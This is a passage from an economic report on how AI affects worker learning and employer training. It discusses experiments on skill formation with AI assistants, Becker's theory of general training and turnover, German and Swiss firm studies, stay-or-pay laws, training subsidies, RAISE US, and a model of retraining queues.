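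The company did not choose the order of the teams at random, and many agents in the comparison team were too experienced to take part in the normal training. Adjusting for experience reduced the estimated effect from 14 to 9 percent. There were only five teams, each with its own trainer, so one or two unusually good trainers could have influenced the result. The margins of error do not fully reflect this possibility, because the researchers calculated them as if the company had introduced the system agent by agent.

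Some of what the agents learned was specific to the company, such as its rules on pensions, so the company had more reason to pay for this training than for a general course on AI.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

The software company's assistant sometimes broke down, so Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could observe agents working without it. During breakdowns, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The improvement was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions most closely from the start. This suggests that the agents had learned from the assistant. But breakdowns were rare, and the estimated gain was, oddly, larger without the assistant than with it, so the chats during breakdowns may have been unusual or the estimates may be imprecise.

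Experiments with people learning something new have been less encouraging. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 15 percentage points lower, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. It finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

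The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, published the size of each group.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
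| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups in this table are tiny and people chose their own approach, so it is not a reliable guide to using AI well. Those who asked only about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with, and even they scored about the same as the average developer without AI. The study also used a chat assistant from 2024, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using newer tools that write code with little input from the user.

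*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments on simpler skills. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions, and gave a random group an AI assistant that would provide the answer on request. After 10 to 15 minutes they removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

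| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstates the harm because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed many weak participants from the control group but few from the AI group, whose assistant had solved the problems for them. In the second experiment, they instead screened people with a short test before the AI was available. The gap fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

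It is also unclear whether people had lost any ability. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and some may have been less willing to do work that the AI had just been doing for them. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Nobody took a later test, so the effect might have disappeared within an hour.

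Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, did test people later and found the opposite effect. They had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, some with AI and some without. Students who had used AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

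Part of the disagreement may come from participants' different goals. Anand and Idan's students, who also learned more with AI, had three days to study and could win a $150 bonus for a high exam score. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to work as fast as possible and paid them all the same amount. An employee with a deadline is usually in a situation more like the developers', so learning at work may suffer unless employers set aside time for it.

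Training might also help by changing how people use AI. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction in an introductory programming course at a North American university improved students' use of prompts aimed at learning. The students also took a test on paper, without AI, about six weeks later. Employers could copy this design, because better prompts do not necessarily lead to better skills.

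Testing people without AI makes sense if their job includes catching an AI model's mistakes, because they need to understand the work to do that, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users did worst at finding errors. For a routine email, the test is probably unfair, since people will nearly always have AI. A trainee programmer who hands work to AI also has more to lose than an experienced one who hands over familiar work, because the trainee may never develop the skill.

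Employers' usual data will not show how AI affects learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use mostly capture people applying skills they already have, while the experiments that measure new skills are small. It treats the long-term effect on learning as an open question. A much larger trial, registered by Bloom and Moore (2026) in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, may help to answer it. The trial covers thousands of sales and support staff at a large technology firm, which gave AI tools to a random group over several quarters in 2024 and 2025. Bloom and Moore plan to examine whether any gains came from workers improving or from the less productive ones leaving, since the firm's average sales figures would look the same either way.

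## Why employers train, and what German and Swiss firms did as AI spread

Most employees will take a course in using AI only if their employer pays for it and gives them time to attend. Yet in a Harris Poll survey for the education-benefits provider EdAssist, 42 percent of employees said they were expected to learn AI on their own, according to HRD's *Should employers teach AI skills to workers who'll eventually leave?* Firms pay for a great deal of general training, so the usual explanation for not teaching AI skills, that a trained worker can take them to a competitor, is at best incomplete.

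### Who gains from general training

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, analysed a labour market in which firms compete freely and pay workers the full value of what they produce. If a course makes someone more productive everywhere, rival firms will offer higher pay, and the firm that provided the course has to match them. Such a firm breaks even on a trainee when

*what the trainee could have produced without the course + the firm's later gain = the trainee's wage + the full cost of the course.*

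If a worker's pay rises after a course by as much as their output, the firm gains nothing afterward from having trained them. It will offer the course only to someone who accepts a lower wage during the training. For example, a worker who could have produced $45,000 in the year they took a $5,000 course would earn $40,000 that year. So firms in Becker's market provide general training, but the workers pay for it.

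Many workers can't take a pay cut in return for training. They may have no savings to live on, and they have to trust the firm to deliver the training afterwards.

In real labour markets, changing jobs is costly, so a firm can pay workers somewhat less than they produce. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, show that this is not enough to make the firm pay for training. If moving costs every worker $4,000 regardless of skill, the firm keeps $4,000 from each worker, trained or not, and gains nothing by training them. It gains only if skilled workers lose more by moving, as in this invented case.

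| | Before the course | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's yearly output | $50,000 | $53,000 | +$3,000 |
| What the worker would lose by changing jobs | $4,000 | $5,000 | +$1,000 |
| Yearly pay | $46,000 | $48,000 | +$2,000 |

Pay rises by less than output, which economists call *wage compression*, and the firm keeps the difference of $1,000 a year. Acemoglu and Pischke list several possible causes: other employers may not be able to tell what the worker has learned, finding another job takes time, and unions and minimum wages can raise pay at the bottom more than at the top.

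The first of these causes gives employers and workers opposing interests in certificates. A recognised certificate signals a worker's skills to other firms, which helps the worker but reduces the employer's share of the gains from training. Employers sometimes pay for certified training anyway. German apprentices take exams set by outside boards, yet Acemoglu and Pischke cite an estimate that each apprentice cost a large German firm over 7,500 marks a year, after subtracting the value of what the apprentice produced.

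Booth and Zoega, in *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?*, point out that a firm can gain from training even if pay rises by the same percentage as output. If both rose by 6 percent in the example, pay would reach $48,760 and the firm would keep $4,240, which is $240 more than before. Wage compression in the percentage sense, where pay rises by a smaller percentage than output, increases the firm's incentive to train but is not essential to it.

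### What turnover does to the calculation

Suppose the course costs the firm $5,000, the skill keeps its value, and 20 percent of trained workers leave at the end of each year. For each person trained, the firm gains $1,000 in the first year, an average of $800 in the second because a fifth have left, $640 in the third, and so on. Without discounting, these gains total $1,000 ÷ 0.20 = $5,000, so the firm breaks even. If 30 percent leave each year, it recovers only about $3,300.

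| Rise in yearly pay | Firm's yearly gain while the worker stays | Recovered if 20% leave each year | Recovered if 30% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,500 | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $3,333 |
| $3,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last row describes Becker's market, where the firm recovers nothing however long people stay. The first row looks best for the employer, but a smaller pay rise might also make more people leave.

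The course adds $3,000 a year to the worker's output at any employer, so it covers its cost in under two years. A firm with 30 percent turnover would still refuse to pay for it. This is the main economic argument for public support of workplace training.

Spain's sharp restriction of temporary contracts in early 2022 provides unusually good evidence that turnover affects employer training. *Restricting Temporary Contracts Increases Firm-Provided Training* (Adrjan, Jessen and Victoria Lanzón, 2026) compared 3.1 million job advertisements from before and after the change. Before it, only 3 percent of advertisements offered training in the occupations that relied most on temporary contracts, compared with 8 percent in those that relied on them least. By 2024 the gap had closed. Advertisements in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK showed no comparable rise. Advertised training may not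 be delivered, but Spain's labour force survey also recorded some increase in people taking formal training. Part of the increase came from firms that already trained doing more of the hiring.

### How much employers already pay for

Brosch, Lergetporer and Schoner (2025), in *Worker Beliefs About Firm Training*, surveyed 3,701 German workers aged 25 to 55. More than half had taken employer-provided training in the past year. Of those, 98 percent said their employer had paid at least part of the cost, and 83 percent of workers described the skills as at least partly useful at other firms. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Becker's theory, but an employer that pays for training may recover the money through lower wages, and workers might not notice.

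Competition between employers may also do less harm to learning than Becker's argument suggests. Silliman and Willén (2025), in *Beyond Training*, found that Norwegian workers built up more skill where employers competed harder for them. They learned mostly by teaching themselves, practising and learning from colleagues, because better offers from other employers made the effort worthwhile. This suggests that people whose employers give them an AI tool but no course may still learn to use it, provided they have the time.

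### What holds employers back

A common worry about training is that competitors will poach the trained workers. HRD cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that workers with AI skills can earn up to 56 percent more than their peers, which would give a competitor plenty of room to outbid the firm that trained them. But Mohrenweiser, Zwick and Backes-Gellner (2013), in *Poaching and Firm-sponsored Training*, found that only about 3 percent of German firms that train apprentices were victims of poaching. The victims were typically in a temporary slump and could not match a rival's offer. They cut their intake of apprentices slightly, and in the version published in 2019, Mohrenweiser and colleagues conclude that these firms hardly changed their training at all.

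The study could not count firms that never trained anyone because they feared poaching. It also covers apprentices in a country where changing employers after training is relatively uncommon, so it may understate the problem for American firms teaching AI skills. Still, ordinary turnover seems a bigger obstacle than deliberate poaching. A firm also loses its investment when a trained worker moves to another city.

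Lost working time can cost more than the course. Becker counted the output a trainee gives up as part of the cost of training, and in the German survey 96 percent of trainees had trained at least partly during working hours. Suppose the $5,000 in the example consists of a $2,000 fee and 60 hours of work worth $50 an hour. A free online course of the same length would still cost the employer $3,000 in lost work.

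Brosch and colleagues found that workers at firms of above-median size were 13 percentage points more likely to have trained in the past year than workers at smaller firms, after adjusting for age, sex, skill level and working hours. A company with thousands of staff can reuse a course many times, while a company with six may have to close the front desk so that someone can attend. However, Mohrenweiser and colleagues found that smaller, lower-paying firms managed to keep their most productive apprentices.

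Uncertainty about how long a skill will stay useful may be the most serious barrier to training in AI tools. If the skill in the example became useless after three years, the firm would recover $2,440 with 20 percent turnover and $2,190 with 30 percent. Even if nobody left, it would recover only $3,000. Keeping staff longer would barely help, so the firm would need a cheaper course or one that taught a longer-lasting skill.

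Muehlemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training*, reports that 10 percent of large German firms introduced AI in 2023 and 9.6 percent stopped using it. Some of these changes may reflect inconsistent survey answers, but a manager whose firm has dropped one AI system has good reason to hesitate before paying for a long course on the next. This may be one reason workplace courses are short. In an official German survey cited by Brosch and colleagues, half of the courses lasted eight hours or less.

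Instead of training workers, employers can hire people who already have the skill or use software to do the work. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (2026), Barrero, Bloom and colleagues asked US executives in March 2026 how much their firms would spend on AI that year, counting software, hardware, technical support and worker training together. The average was $2,068 per employee, but more than half of the firms planned to spend $200 or less. At $200 per employee, one $5,000 course would use the entire AI budget for 25 people. The executives also expected AI to reduce hiring over the next year, by 0.8 percent for people with degrees and 1.1 percent for people without.

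Evidence is mixed on whether earlier technologies led firms to train less. Muehlemann cites a study of several countries by Brunello and colleagues, in which firms that adopted advanced digital technologies tended to invest less in training per employee. He also cites Heß and colleagues, who found that German workers highly exposed to automation were less likely to get training from their firm. Other studies he reviews found that new machinery or software led firms to train more. *AI Adoption and Workplace Training* (Muehlemann 2024), an earlier version of his research, reports that Brunello and colleagues found the technologies increased training in countries with strong job protection and reduced it where protection was weak. This fits the payback calculation, since people tend to stay longer in protected jobs.

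### What workers expect

Training depends on workers wanting to attend, even when it is fully paid for. Brosch and colleagues asked workers to imagine their careers six years later, once with two weeks of training every year and once with none. On average, workers expected training to raise their earnings by 8.6 percent, but nearly half expected no gain.

If the pessimists are right, their employers would keep whatever the training adds to output. Firms would then have more reason to pay for training, but workers would have less reason to attend. Workers also considered benefits other than pay. Lower-skilled and higher-skilled workers expected similar percentage gains in earnings, but lower-skilled workers were less likely to think that training would help them succeed or make their work more enjoyable. In the past year, 46 percent of lower-skilled workers had trained, compared with 67 percent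 of higher-skilled workers. Differences in beliefs accounted for only about 12 percent of the gap in the two groups' plans to train.

The researchers also told a randomly chosen group about the career benefits of training and how well adults can learn new skills. This raised the stated chance of training in the next year by a little over 2 percentage points, and by about 3 points among lower-skilled workers. TUM (2026), the Munich university where two of the researchers work, presents this as a cheap way for employers to win staff over, but the experiment measured only what people said they would do immediately after reading the information, not whether they later took a course.

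Nor is reluctance always on the workers' side. One in four said that a supervisor had turned down a request for training.

### Repayment agreements and their legal limits

An employer can protect its investment by making workers who leave early repay the cost. The firm with 30 percent turnover falls about $1,670 short on each course. It could require workers to repay the full $5,000 if they leave after one year and half if they leave after two. About 30 percent of trainees leave after the first year and 21 percent after the second, so the firm would expect to collect 0.30 × $5,000 + 0.21 × $2,500 = $2,025 per trainee, more than enough to cover the shortfall.

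Having to repay training costs makes it harder for workers to leave. A worker offered $2,000 a year more elsewhere would have to repay $5,000 to take the job, and an employer that knows this has less need to raise pay. An employer could also set the debt far above what the course is worth.

In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that would have banned some stay-or-pay agreements, but federal courts blocked it, and in September 2025 the commission stopped defending it, according to WilmerHale's *It’s a TRAP! California and New York Restrict “Stay-or-Pay” Provisions* (2026). California and New York have since passed their own laws restricting these agreements.

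A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 bars most contract terms that leave a worker in debt to the employer when the job ends. Such contracts are void and workers can sue over them, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Employers may still ask for repayment of tuition towards a transferable credential, under certain conditions. For example, the agreement must be separate from the employment contract, according to Mondaq's *Stay or Pay*, which also lists exceptions for retention bonuses and apprenticeship programmes. An urgent amendment on contract dates followed on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB1697*, 2026).

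New York passed a similar law in December 2025 and narrowed it in February 2026, but it is not yet in force. The law firm Littler puts the effective date at 19 December 2026, one year after the original signing, while another firm, Jackson Lewis, gives 13 February 2027. New York also lets employers recover the cost of transferable credentials, but not of training that is specific to the employer or required by safety and compliance rules.

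These exceptions roughly match Becker's division of costs. A worker may have to repay the cost of a qualification that other employers value, while the firm pays for teaching its own systems. An employer would therefore find it hard to use a repayment agreement for a short course in its in-house AI tool in New York, and probably in California too.

### German firms that adopted AI

German firms also train through apprenticeships, which are how about half of each generation enters work. Apprentices split their time between a firm and a vocational school for two to three and a half years. Taxpayers fund the school, and the firm pays for the workplace training and a wage well below a skilled worker's.

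Muehlemann used an annual survey of about 3,000 German workplaces from 2019 to 2023. Over that period, the share using AI rose from 4 to 6.1 percent among firms with fewer than 250 employees and from 10 to 24 percent among larger ones. AI users tended to be bigger, pay better and train more from the start, so simply comparing them with other firms would have exaggerated the effect of AI.

The study instead uses *difference-in-differences*. It measures how much a firm's training changed after it adopted AI and subtracts the change over the same years at firms that never adopted it. Because firms adopted in different years, it does this separately for each year's adopters and averages the results. A positive result can come largely from cuts at the other firms. If adopters took on 4 percent more apprentices while the other firms took on 9 percent fewer, the estimated effect would be 14 percent,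 because 1.04 ÷ 0.91 is about 1.14.

The ranges in the table come from the standard errors in the paper. Continuing training means courses or seminars for existing staff that the firm supports with money or time off.

| | Estimated change after adopting AI | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| New apprentices, at firms that take any | +14% | +5% to +24% |
| Share of firms offering apprenticeships | −1.0 points | −4.2 to +2.2 points |
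| Share of firms offering continuing training | +4.1 points | +0.1 to +8.1 points |
| Share of employees in continuing training | +1.9 points | −1.9 to +5.7 points |

The rise in apprentices is the best-supported result. Muehlemann suggests that firms were preparing young people for new tasks that AI creates, and that apprenticeships are a cheap way to do so. The study found no significant change in how many people firms hired or lost.

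It is less clear whether AI increased the total number of apprenticeships. The 14 percent estimate leaves out firms in any year they take no apprentices, so firms that gave up training do not lower it. Firms took on apprentices in just under a third of the survey's yearly records. If that share fell by 1 percentage point, the best estimate, the total would still rise by about 10 percent. If it fell by 4.2 points, the largest fall in the plausible range, the total would fall slightly. This calculation is rough because the firms that stop training may be smaller than average. But the estimated effect on whether firms train became more negative in the years after adoption, though it was never statistically significant.

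The share of firms providing continuing training rose only modestly, from around 60 percent, and there is no clear sign that a larger share of employees took part. Training seemed to shift towards staff doing highly skilled work, whose share of trainees was 9.5 percentage points higher three years after adoption. However, only firms that adopted AI in 2020 could be followed for that long, and the average shift over all years after adoption was 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant. If the shift is real, training is moving away from the workers whose simpler tasks AI is most likely to take over.

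Muehlemann does not interpret any of these results as strictly causal. Adopters and other firms had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes a causal reading more plausible. But a new chief executive keen on both technology and training could produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect. The main analysis leaves out firms that tried AI and gave it up. When a simpler method includes them, the rise in apprentices is about 7 percent.

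The results for continuing training also depend on the period. The 2024 version, which covered only 2019 to 2021, found that firms adopting AI provided less of it. The pandemic disrupted training in those years, and the later version uses more data and a better method, but the result changed from negative to positive between versions, so it deserves little weight. Apprenticeships increased in both versions.

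Most of the data also predate ChatGPT, and the survey asked about deep learning and pattern recognition. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 had the largest rise in new apprentices, about 34 percent. Muehlemann suggests this might reflect more advanced AI. But among all AI users in the survey, the share offering apprenticeships fell from 34 percent in 2022 to 12 percent in 2023. Both results come from small groups of firms observed for a single year, so neither is a sound basis for a forecast.

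### Swiss firms and the training pipeline

Swiss firms were more pessimistic when asked about the future. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) ran an experiment with recruiters at more than 2,800 firms, covering over 100 occupations. The recruiters read hypothetical scenarios about automation and said how it would change the number of training places they offered.

Gschwendt, Schilter and Wolter (2024) described the design in their registered plan, *The Effect of Automation on Firm-Based Training*. Each recruiter would see three of nine scenarios, chosen at random. According to an internal analysis in each scenario, nothing would change for two, four or six years, after which machines would take over 20, 40 or 60 percent of a trained specialist's tasks. The recruiter would then have to decide how many apprentices to take on in the current year.

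Recruiters planned larger cuts when automation would come sooner or cover more tasks. The cuts were also larger at big firms and in routine or AI-exposed occupations.

A firm might make such cuts for two reasons. It may expect to need fewer trained specialists, or it may still need them but no longer want to train them, which Gschwendt and Schilter call an "erosion of the training pipeline". They attribute less than a third of the average cut to this erosion and the rest to lower demand for the occupation. The share due to erosion was substantially higher when machines would take over a large part of the work, and in routine and AI-exposed occupations.

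*Training in the Age of AI*, a theoretical paper from 2025, explains why firms might stop training people they still need. Junior staff have traditionally done menial work in return for training. If AI does that work, they have less to offer. In the paper's model, apprenticeships are sure to remain at least as profitable as before if a graduate working with AI produces more than about 2.7 times what AI produces alone. If AI alone produced work worth $40,000 a year, a graduate with AI would have to produce about $109,000. Below that level, apprenticeships may or may not survive. The threshold depends on the model's assumptions. The argument applies most to employers that make money from apprentices during the training itself. Employers that accept a loss during training so they can hire skilled people later have more reason to continue.

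### Why the German and Swiss results differ

The German survey recorded what firms had done, while the Swiss recruiters described what they would do in hypothetical scenarios. A recruiter loses nothing by announcing a 30 percent cut in such a scenario, and may not make that decision in practice. The scenarios also treated automation as certain, whereas a real manager might wait to see whether the software works. But researchers can ask about plans for situations that no existing data cover, and the Swiss experiment was designed to study AI that most of the German firms had not yet bought.

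The studies also concern different events. The recruiters had to imagine machines taking over a fixed share of a specialist's work, with no mention of extra orders or new tasks. The German firms chose to adopt AI, perhaps because they were growing or saw new uses for it. A firm could take on more apprentices after installing a system that helps its staff, and still plan to cut apprenticeships if it expected a different system to do most of the staff's work.

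*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025), an experiment with German tax advisers, found that firms underestimated how much of their work machines could do. Firms that received information about this said they would train more, but they didn't change their short-run hiring plans. Training existing staff and taking on beginners are separate decisions, so an employer might train its staff more while taking on fewer beginners.

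Researchers could compare the number of apprentices each Swiss firm took on in 2025 and 2026 with the cuts it had announced, to see whether the firms that had expected to react strongly to automation did so once they began using AI.

### Subsidies, levies and shared training

A subsidy reduces the cost an employer has to recover. The firm with 30 percent turnover would need about $1,670 per course to break even, so a subsidy of $1,700 would change its decision. But the government would also pay firms that were going to train anyway, the same deadweight loss as with the Swiss vouchers. If employers claimed the subsidy for 1,000 courses and would have provided 600 of them without it, each additional course would cost the public $4,250. A subsidy limited to small firms, or to workers who had received no training in recent years, would probably waste less.

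A subsidy that covers only fees may also miss the larger cost, which is the working time spent on training. It would pay nothing towards a free online course that takes 60 working hours.

A training levy charges all employers, usually a percentage of their payroll, and returns money to those that train. The main argument for it is that firms that rely on hiring other firms' trainees have to contribute. A company that employs 100 people at $50,000 each and pays a 1 percent levy owes $50,000, and can reclaim the cost of ten $5,000 courses. If it previously provided no courses, those ten are now effectively free. If it already provided 15, it can reclaim the $50,000 without adding any, and a sixteenth would cost as much as before. A levy therefore has most effect on firms that train little, but it also gives them a reason to relabel routine meetings as training. The low rate of poaching in Germany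 also weakens the case for a levy there, though not necessarily in countries where people change jobs more often.

Firms can also train together. If 30 percent of trained workers leave each year but half of them move to another firm in the same scheme, the group loses only 15 percent a year. If every member gains $1,000 a year from a trained worker, the group recovers $1,000 ÷ 0.15 = $6,667 on a $5,000 course that no member would have paid for alone. Sharing also spreads the cost of designing a course, which helps small firms most. It is hard to get competitors to join and keep paying, because each would do better if the others paid. An outside organiser can help, as in the sector programmes that several employers use to find staff.

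The evidence for the Spanish reform is stronger than the evidence for any of these calculations, because training offers rose after the reform changed how long firms could expect workers to stay. But restricting temporary contracts is a large change to make for the sake of training, and it would do little to encourage training in a skill that is out of date in three years.

All of these measures make training more profitable for employers that still want trained people. If the Swiss recruiters' answers are a fair guide, such employers account for less than a third of the apprenticeships at risk. Paying firms to keep training for an occupation in which they expect to hire fewer people could leave young workers with a qualification but no job. A government could reduce that risk by limiting support for apprenticeships to occupations where employers still recruit trained specialists, and by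 paying part of it only once the apprentice has found skilled work.

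## Whether retraining can keep pace with fast AI adoption

Past evaluations of retraining mostly cover periods when few workers retrained at once and most jobs around them stayed the same. Fast AI adoption could send far more people to the same courses, and then to the same vacancies, within a few years. The best-funded new US effort to prepare for this, RAISE US, has secured more than $735 million. If that money were spent on training places of average cost and effect, it would put fewer than 2,000 more people in work. Faster automation may also push more displaced workers out of the labour force. In one new economic model, three times as many leave when the same amount of automation arrives in about four years instead of 15.

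### What RAISE US has started

Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US in June 2026 with more than $500 million from AI companies, other employers and foundations. Its main partners are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. Allen (2026), in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*, reports that by late October Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart had joined, and total commitments had passed $735 million. The group aims for $1 billion. The commitments are spread over several years, so it cannot spend all of the money now.

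RAISE US plans to test ideas with governors and employers, then persuade others to copy what works. The table combines the Rockefeller Foundation's launch announcement, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), with later reports.

| Where | What RAISE US supports or plans | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | An AI-powered career guidance platform, Arkansas LAUNCH | Support announced in June |
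| Maryland | Paid service years in health care and education; a fund for new ways to help people change careers; help for displaced workers starting businesses | Plans announced in June |
| Connecticut | Training people to work with AI | Pilot still undefined in July |
| Utah | No specific project named at the launch | Partnership announced in June |
| Nationwide | Apprenticeships in advanced manufacturing, sponsored by Bank of America | Plans announced in June |
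| Nationwide | $1 million partnership on state AI policy with the National Governors Association | Findings due in February 2027 |

None of these announcements includes the number of people trained or placed in jobs. In July, the Connecticut governor's office told CT Mirror (2026) that the state was still shaping its pilot.

RAISE US intends to judge its programmes by whether people get and keep good jobs. This is better than counting enrolments, but it would still credit a programme with jobs that people would have found anyway. The group's research partners could estimate what would have happened without the programme. Researchers at Brown University will use methods from Opportunity Insights, the research group where Raj Chetty works, according to the Watson School's *Watson School launches Workforce Development Policy Lab*.

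Some of the companies that fund RAISE US make products that may displace the workers it helps. Corporate money will not fund its policy lab, which limits one conflict of interest. But the group focuses on helping employers and workers adapt, an approach CT Mirror contrasts with proposals to tax AI companies or guarantee people an income.

### How far the money would go

At the average cost of $13,000 a place, $500 million would buy about 38,000 training places. If each place raised the chance of having a job by two to three percentage points, roughly 800 to 1,150 more people would be in work. The October total of $735 million would buy about 57,000 places and put 1,100 to 1,700 more people in work. Ramírez and colleagues project that 11 million workers may need a different job, and the original $500 million would pay to train about one in 290 of them.

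These figures leave out higher pay for people who would have had a job anyway. If 38,000 trainees each earned $1,000 more a year, their combined gain would be about $38 million a year. Per Scholas raised earnings by nearly five times the average, while several other programmes had no detectable effect. The trials behind the average did not cover apprenticeships, which RAISE US plans to expand.

The calculation also treats RAISE US as a buyer of training places, but its main aim is to change how states and employers spend their own money. WIOA training vouchers reach about 200,000 people a year. If a RAISE US pilot showed how to raise those people's employment rate by one percentage point, 2,000 more would have jobs each year. That is more than the group could achieve by spending its first $500 million on average training places. So RAISE US would probably achieve more through careful evaluation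 than by training many people. But a trial that starts in 2027 and follows people for two years cannot guide state budgets until about 2030.

### A queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models what happens when displaced workers arrive faster than the retraining system can handle them. The number who complete the process each year is

*M = Z(1 − exp(−ρU/Z)),*

where *U* is the number of people waiting or training, *Z* is the most the system can handle in a year, and *ρ* is the rate at which each person would finish if there were no queue. "Completing" means returning to work, so *Z* depends on instructors, course places, career advisers and help with moving, among other things.

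Suppose the system can handle 100 people a year and *ρ* is 0.5, so a person would take two years on average if there were no queue.

| People waiting or training | Completions a year | Completions per person | Completions if capacity were unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.49 | 5 |
| 100 | 39 | 0.39 | 50 |
| 400 | 86 | 0.22 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 0.10 | 500 |

When the number of people rises from 100 to 400, completions rise from 39 to 86, so the system looks more productive to an official who looks only at completions. But completions per person fall from 0.39 to 0.22. If the queue stayed at 400, the average time to finish would rise from about two and a half years to more than four and a half.

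Each new arrival also slows down everyone else. With 400 people in the system, one more person contributes 0.22 completions a year but reduces the others' combined completions by 0.15, so the total rises by only about 0.07.

In the full model, people can also give up and leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. They compare the value of leaving with that of continuing. A longer queue makes continuing less attractive, as does the lower pay that results when many retrained people enter the same industries at once.

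Levy Yeyati compares two transitions in which AI eventually takes over the same 35 percent of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in the slower transition and 4.4 years in the faster one. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force persistently is 8 percent in the slower transition and 26 percent in the faster one.

Only the 26 percent figure is a prediction, because Levy Yeyati set the model to produce 8 percent for the slower transition. The 8 percent is based on a January 2024 survey of displaced US workers. The survey recorded people's situation at one moment, so some of those it counted as having left may return to work.

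The model also assumes that AI displaces many workers. When the transition begins, AI has already displaced a tenth of the 35 percent, which leaves about 31.5 percent of the workforce, or more than 50 million Americans, still to be displaced. That would be nearly five times the McKinsey projection. On these assumptions, the faster transition pushes about 8 percent of the workforce out of the labour market, compared with 2.5 percent in the slower one. The queue would be shorter if AI replaced fewer workers, or if firms reduced staff by not replacing people who left.

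### Whether capacity can grow

The main result assumes that the system can return 2.6 percent of the workforce to work each year and that this capacity never grows. Nobody has measured the true figure. WIOA trained only about 37,000 dislocated workers in its 2024 programme year, but the model's capacity includes every route back to work, and most people who lose a job find another without WIOA. The result depends heavily on the assumed capacity. With half as much, 24 percent of displaced workers leave even in the slower transition, and 45 percent leave in the faster one.

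Levy Yeyati also tests a retraining system whose capacity grows by 5 percent a year, and calculates how much AI would have to raise productivity for the faster transition to be worth its extra costs. The break-even gain is 7.2 percent with fixed capacity and 6.5 percent with growing capacity, so the growth helps only a little.

In the slower transition, displacement peaks after about seven years at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, while in the faster one it peaks after just over two years at nearly 9 percent. If retraining capacity grew by 5 percent a year, it would be only about a tenth higher by the faster transition's peak, but it would need to have more than tripled to keep up.

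Some kinds of training can expand quickly. The University of Hull's conversion course grew about twentyfold in two years, and an online course can add students at almost no cost. But it is harder to expand individual help or gain employers' trust quickly. Moving lectures online doesn't give a hospital more nurses to supervise trainees. AI tutors might relieve a shortage of instructors, but they would help less if the shortage is in work placements or introductions to employers.

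### Whether there are jobs at the end

In Levy Yeyati's model, everyone who completes the process finds work. The industries that take in displaced workers can always hire more, but at lower pay. Under the paper's assumptions about labour demand, pay there eventually falls by roughly a fifth.

This analysis could be too pessimistic about pay, because AI might also make the growing industries more productive or their customers richer. But it is too optimistic in assuming that AI never displaces anyone from the jobs people retrain for, and that everyone who finishes a course finds work. Truck driving was by far the most common job among WIOA trainees, and some of those drivers might have to retrain again if self-driving trucks spread.

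Levy Yeyati tests whether the result depends on how easily the growing industries absorb people. When they absorb people more easily, the break-even gain rises slightly, from 7.2 percent to between 7.7 and 8.0 percent, probably because people who leave the labour force then give up better-paid jobs. The test does not cover an economy in which employers stop hiring.

Current data make that a reasonable worry. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the economy as a whole. The model leaves out graduates who cannot find a first job, because its queue contains only people who have lost jobs. These graduates are also too young to retire early, so the model's 8 and 26 percent are a poor guide to what would happen to them.

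### When a trainee takes a job someone else would have had

When vacancies are scarce, training can change who gets a job without changing how many people work. Suppose 200 equally qualified people apply for 100 vacancies, so each has a 50 percent chance. A programme trains 50 of them, and employers hire 35 of the trainees. The other 150 applicants compete for the remaining 65 jobs, and their chance falls to 43 percent.

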